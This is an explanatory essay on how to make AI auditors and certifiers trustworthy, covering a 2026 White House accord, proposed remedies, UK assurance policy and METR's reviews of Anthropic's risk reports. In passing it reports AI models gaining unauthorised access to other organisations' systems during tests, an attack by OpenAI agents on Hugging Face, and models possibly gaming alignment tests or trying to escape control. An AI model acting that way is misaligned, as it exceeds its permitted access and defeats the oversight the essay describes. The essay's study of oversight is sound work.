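A web search up to early December 2026 found no public enforcement action or court judgment against a seller of AI assurance or AI safety training for misrepresenting that service. The search covered regulators' announcements, published complaints, law firms' summaries and news reports, mostly from the United States, the UK and the EU. It was not a systematic search of court records, and it would have missed private settlements, arbitration and local cases that nobody reported.

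The count of zero excludes several matters that nearly qualify. TRUSTe, ControlScan and Tested Green sold seals, but not for AI. The British firms that accredited training courses were not selling AI courses. Evolv, IntelliVision and the others made AI products, and their cases concerned what those products could do. The FTC's planned request to METR is not an enforcement action, and the allegations against Delve mainly concern SOC 2 reports.

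Zero cases could mean misleading claims are rare in this market, but there are other plausible explanations. Confidential reports hamper regulators as much as other critics. People harmed by a bad audit may not know there was one, and a company that bought a flattering certificate has little reason to complain about it. Regulators also have limited staff, and people misled by a false promise of income are angrier than people misled by an overstated safety badge.

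A lack of suitable law is a weaker explanation, at least in the United States. The FTC acted against TRUSTe without a special law on privacy seals. It needed only TRUSTe's public promise to run annual checks, and records showing that the company had missed some. AI certifiers make similar promises, but outsiders rarely see their records.

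## What would make auditors and certifiers trustworthy?

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement about the most capable AI models. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls to monitor its models and an internal team to check those controls. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should then assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

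In December the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls. A company could therefore hire an auditor to check its controls a month before it has decided what they must achieve. An auditor hired that early might find gaps in the draft standards, but would then be judging the company by rules the auditor had helped to write.

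Desai complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so a rule that favoured accredited assessors would probably bring it business, but the gap is real. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two different jobs, because an evaluation need not determine whether the company met any criteria.

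### Which remedy fixes which failure?

Reformers have proposed many ways to make examiners more trustworthy, and each deals with a different failure.

| What goes wrong | Proposed remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner lacks the skills | Professional standards or a licence | A skilled examiner can still be lenient |
| A certifier follows poor procedures | Accreditation | The client still chooses and pays |
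| The examiner judges its own advice | A ban on advising audit clients | Clients get less help with fixing faults |
| The examiner wants the client's business next year | Payment from a shared fund, or assigned auditors | Someone has to run the fund fairly |
| The client withholds records | A guaranteed right of access | The examiner may not know what to ask for |
| The client buries a bad result | A right to publish | Some details are secret for good reasons |
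| A careless report costs the examiner nothing | Legal liability | The examiner may narrow the scope to protect itself |
| Nobody notices a lenient examiner | A body that inspects auditors | The inspectors need expertise and independence too |

The consultancy that sold the "Safe AI" badge might employ highly qualified people, so a licensing scheme might not have changed anything. Requiring every report to state its scope beside its conclusion would have helped more.

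Certifiers accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 are already barred from consulting for the clients they certify. Brundage and colleagues would go further in the audits they propose for leading AI developers. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between developers and audit firms in either direction. They would also standardise the terms on which developers hire auditors, so that a developer cannot shop around for a favourable auditor.

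They are less definite about who should pay, but they want reformers to urgently explore alternatives to payment by the developer. One model is the Gujarat pollution experiment, which combined assigned auditors, a central fund and repeat checks. If 200 developers of medical chatbots each paid £5,000 into a fund, it could spend £200,000 of the £1 million on repeating some of the tests and have £4,000 left for each original examination. The fund would assign an examiner from a list of people who understood medicines, and the developer could object only to a conflict of interest. The money might not buy a very thorough test, but no examiner would lose next year's work by failing a chatbot.

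Auditors need a right of access to more than the product. Brundage and colleagues list a model's internal workings, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, with the level of access proportionate to what the audit is meant to establish. A few members of the audit team could inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public might then see a redacted report, while the company's board, and sometimes a regulator, received the full one. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions.

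Liability is harder to get right, because an auditor who can lose money over a careless report has a reason to test properly but also to avoid risky clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest *safe harbours*, which would protect auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practice. A court might struggle to decide what established best practice is in AI.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would be a non-profit that could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and its standards would need final government approval. Congress has begun to consider outside checks on AI developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft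 from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

### Why the UK wants a profession first

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government compared three ways to improve AI assurance: qualifying the people who do it, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start by qualifying people.

The roadmap's argument was mostly about timing. An accreditation body needs a set of requirements to check firms against, and assurance firms do such varied work that one set for all of them would be hard to write. Certifying a method, such as a particular kind of bias audit, could suggest that experts agree on it when they do not, and would make it harder for firms to improve the method later. Certification could also be slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a survey about an international scheme for certifying cybersecurity products,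 in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

The government thought it might be premature even to set up a regulated professional body straight away. It planned a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations, which would spend its first year on groundwork:

- a voluntary code of ethics;
- a framework of the skills that assurance work requires;
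- a map of the information that providers of each type of assurance need from their clients.

A scheme to certify or register individuals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The government cited the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cybersecurity, as an example. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with the first applications due in spring 2026.

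The roadmap cites the World Privacy Forum's 38% figure as part of the case for concern about quality. It presents the figure as a possible share of AI governance tools in general, but the sample cannot support that generalization.

Starting with individual auditors makes sense if the main problem is that they don't know enough, but it does much less to change their incentives. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified, and many still filed false reports. A voluntary code of ethics would give an honest employee something to cite when a manager wanted a softer conclusion, but the client could still switch to another firm.

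Professionals expressed doubts about certification in *Going pro?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's paper on the subject. These doubts are consistent with the government's decision to define the skills before it creates the qualification. They also suggest that employers should not treat an early qualification as proof of good work.

American accountants can take a shorter route because their profession already has licences and independence rules. If the AICPA revises its SOC 2 criteria to account for AI, as KPMG expects, AI will become part of an examination that many companies already buy. But an accountant who can check when a former employee lost access to a system may not know how to test a chatbot's advice on drug doses. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background qualifies someone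 to assess everything.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader also needs to know how much an auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to make this clear.

| Level | What the auditors do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company, and report mainly on a particular system | The best of current practice, and the recommended starting point for frontier AI |
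| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted, and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Do enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

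Suppose a developer claims that it reviews the logs of all its AI agents and investigates every attempt to break into another computer. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the company's description of this process and test one of the agents. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could sample the logs, ask staff how they responded to each warning, and find out which agents the process missed. Even an honest company could fail at this level. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to establish that nobody had altered the logs or hidden a group of agents.

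In 2026, preparing records for an outside evaluator led Anthropic to find a security incident it had overlooked. The company had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit evaluator, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

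Brundage and colleagues treat the timing of audits separately from the levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They want periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover settings that can change overnight. The accord would allow a developer to hire an auditor in December and receive one report the following autumn, which might describe models the company had already replaced.

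### METR's work with Anthropic

METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic but has said it takes no funding from frontier developers (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), so it has no fee to lose by criticising them.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed an early one in October 2025 (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025), and Anthropic gave METR drafts both with and without redactions. An outside reviewer who sees both versions can judge whether the redactions make the public argument look stronger than it is.

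In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument rested partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the models. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because its own tests and other evidence suggested that the model could not do such research, but it would probably have disagreed based on the company's evidence alone. When Anthropic planned changes to its report, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and advised people to read the original.

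METR reached a similar split verdict in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

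The terms of that review were poor. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. A review this critical is good evidence that METR was willing to annoy Anthropic and that Anthropic tolerated it. But a veto makes favourable reviews harder to trust. If a company commissioned ten reviews, five of them critical, and blocked four of the critical ones, the public would see five favourable reviews and one critical one.

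METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which the companies had no right to approve publication. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team has six members, who use company hardware and office space and have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

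But the company can still remove confidential details. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

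METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. A second evaluator with the same access could check the hidden evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, but they do not necessarily repeat METR's work.

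### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit.

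Curi gives further examples. One of the lead outside investigators of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR, a move that a waiting period might have delayed. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from leading developers are well placed to judge what models can do. They have a point, since a rule as strict as the one for accountants might leave few qualified evaluators today. But disclosing such ties takes little effort and lets readers discount the work if they wish.

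The October review, which came after Gyges wrote, is some evidence against the idea that friendships make METR too gentle. It doesn't answer another of Gyges's objections, that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. In September, Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisor after an unwelcome report, Anthropic could end METR's access, although doing so would attract a good deal of attention.

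METR's model would also be hard to extend to the rest of the market. Six specialists can spend weeks inside one of the world's most valuable AI companies because donors and the public care about what they find. Donors are unlikely to fund a similar team to examine the medicines chatbot. Smaller products will probably still need examiners who charge for their work, so reformers will eventually have to address the problem of payment.

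### Objections to stricter rules

A large accounting firm can spread the cost of accreditation, licences and inspections over thousands of clients, but a start-up of five excellent red-teamers may not survive it. Small developers have the same difficulty paying for audits. Desai accepts that a process too expensive for them would leave gaps in the market, and suggests matching the requirements to the risks. Company size would be a poor guide to those risks, since a tiny company can sell a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose. Subsidising small firms' audits, or letting them share test questions, might be fairer than exempting them.

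Another objection is that established firms will write the rules to suit themselves. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so the companies under examination will help decide what an examination requires. Assessors also have an interest in the rules. The contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* include people from METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, which could all gain from wider use of outside assessment. It would be difficult to write sensible rules without the companies and assessors, because they know the work. But hospitals, patients' groups and others who rely on the results could join them, and a government that must approve the final standards could reject those that mainly keep out competitors.

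Some researchers worry that standards will arrive before anyone knows what they should contain. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators have valuable work to do, but that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and they can't easily tell whether models score well on alignment tests only because training taught them to game the tests. Companies also rarely make risk claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

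This is a good reason not to fix pass marks for such tests yet, but a weaker reason to delay rules about auditors' conduct. An auditor can disclose who paid, keep records of failed tests and state what the client refused to show, even if nobody knows which test is best. Publishing that information would also help researchers learn which methods work. For narrower products, some tests are already good enough. For example, pharmacists know what a dangerous dose is and can count how often a chatbot recommends one.

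Finally, better auditors could make weak evidence more persuasive. A certificate from a licensed examiner at an accredited firm would impress the pharmacy manager more than the consultancy's badge, even if the examiner and the consultancy had read the same three documents. METR's October review could be misused in a similar way. Anthropic could truthfully advertise that independent experts agreed the risk was low, but leave out that those experts thought Anthropic's report had not shown this.
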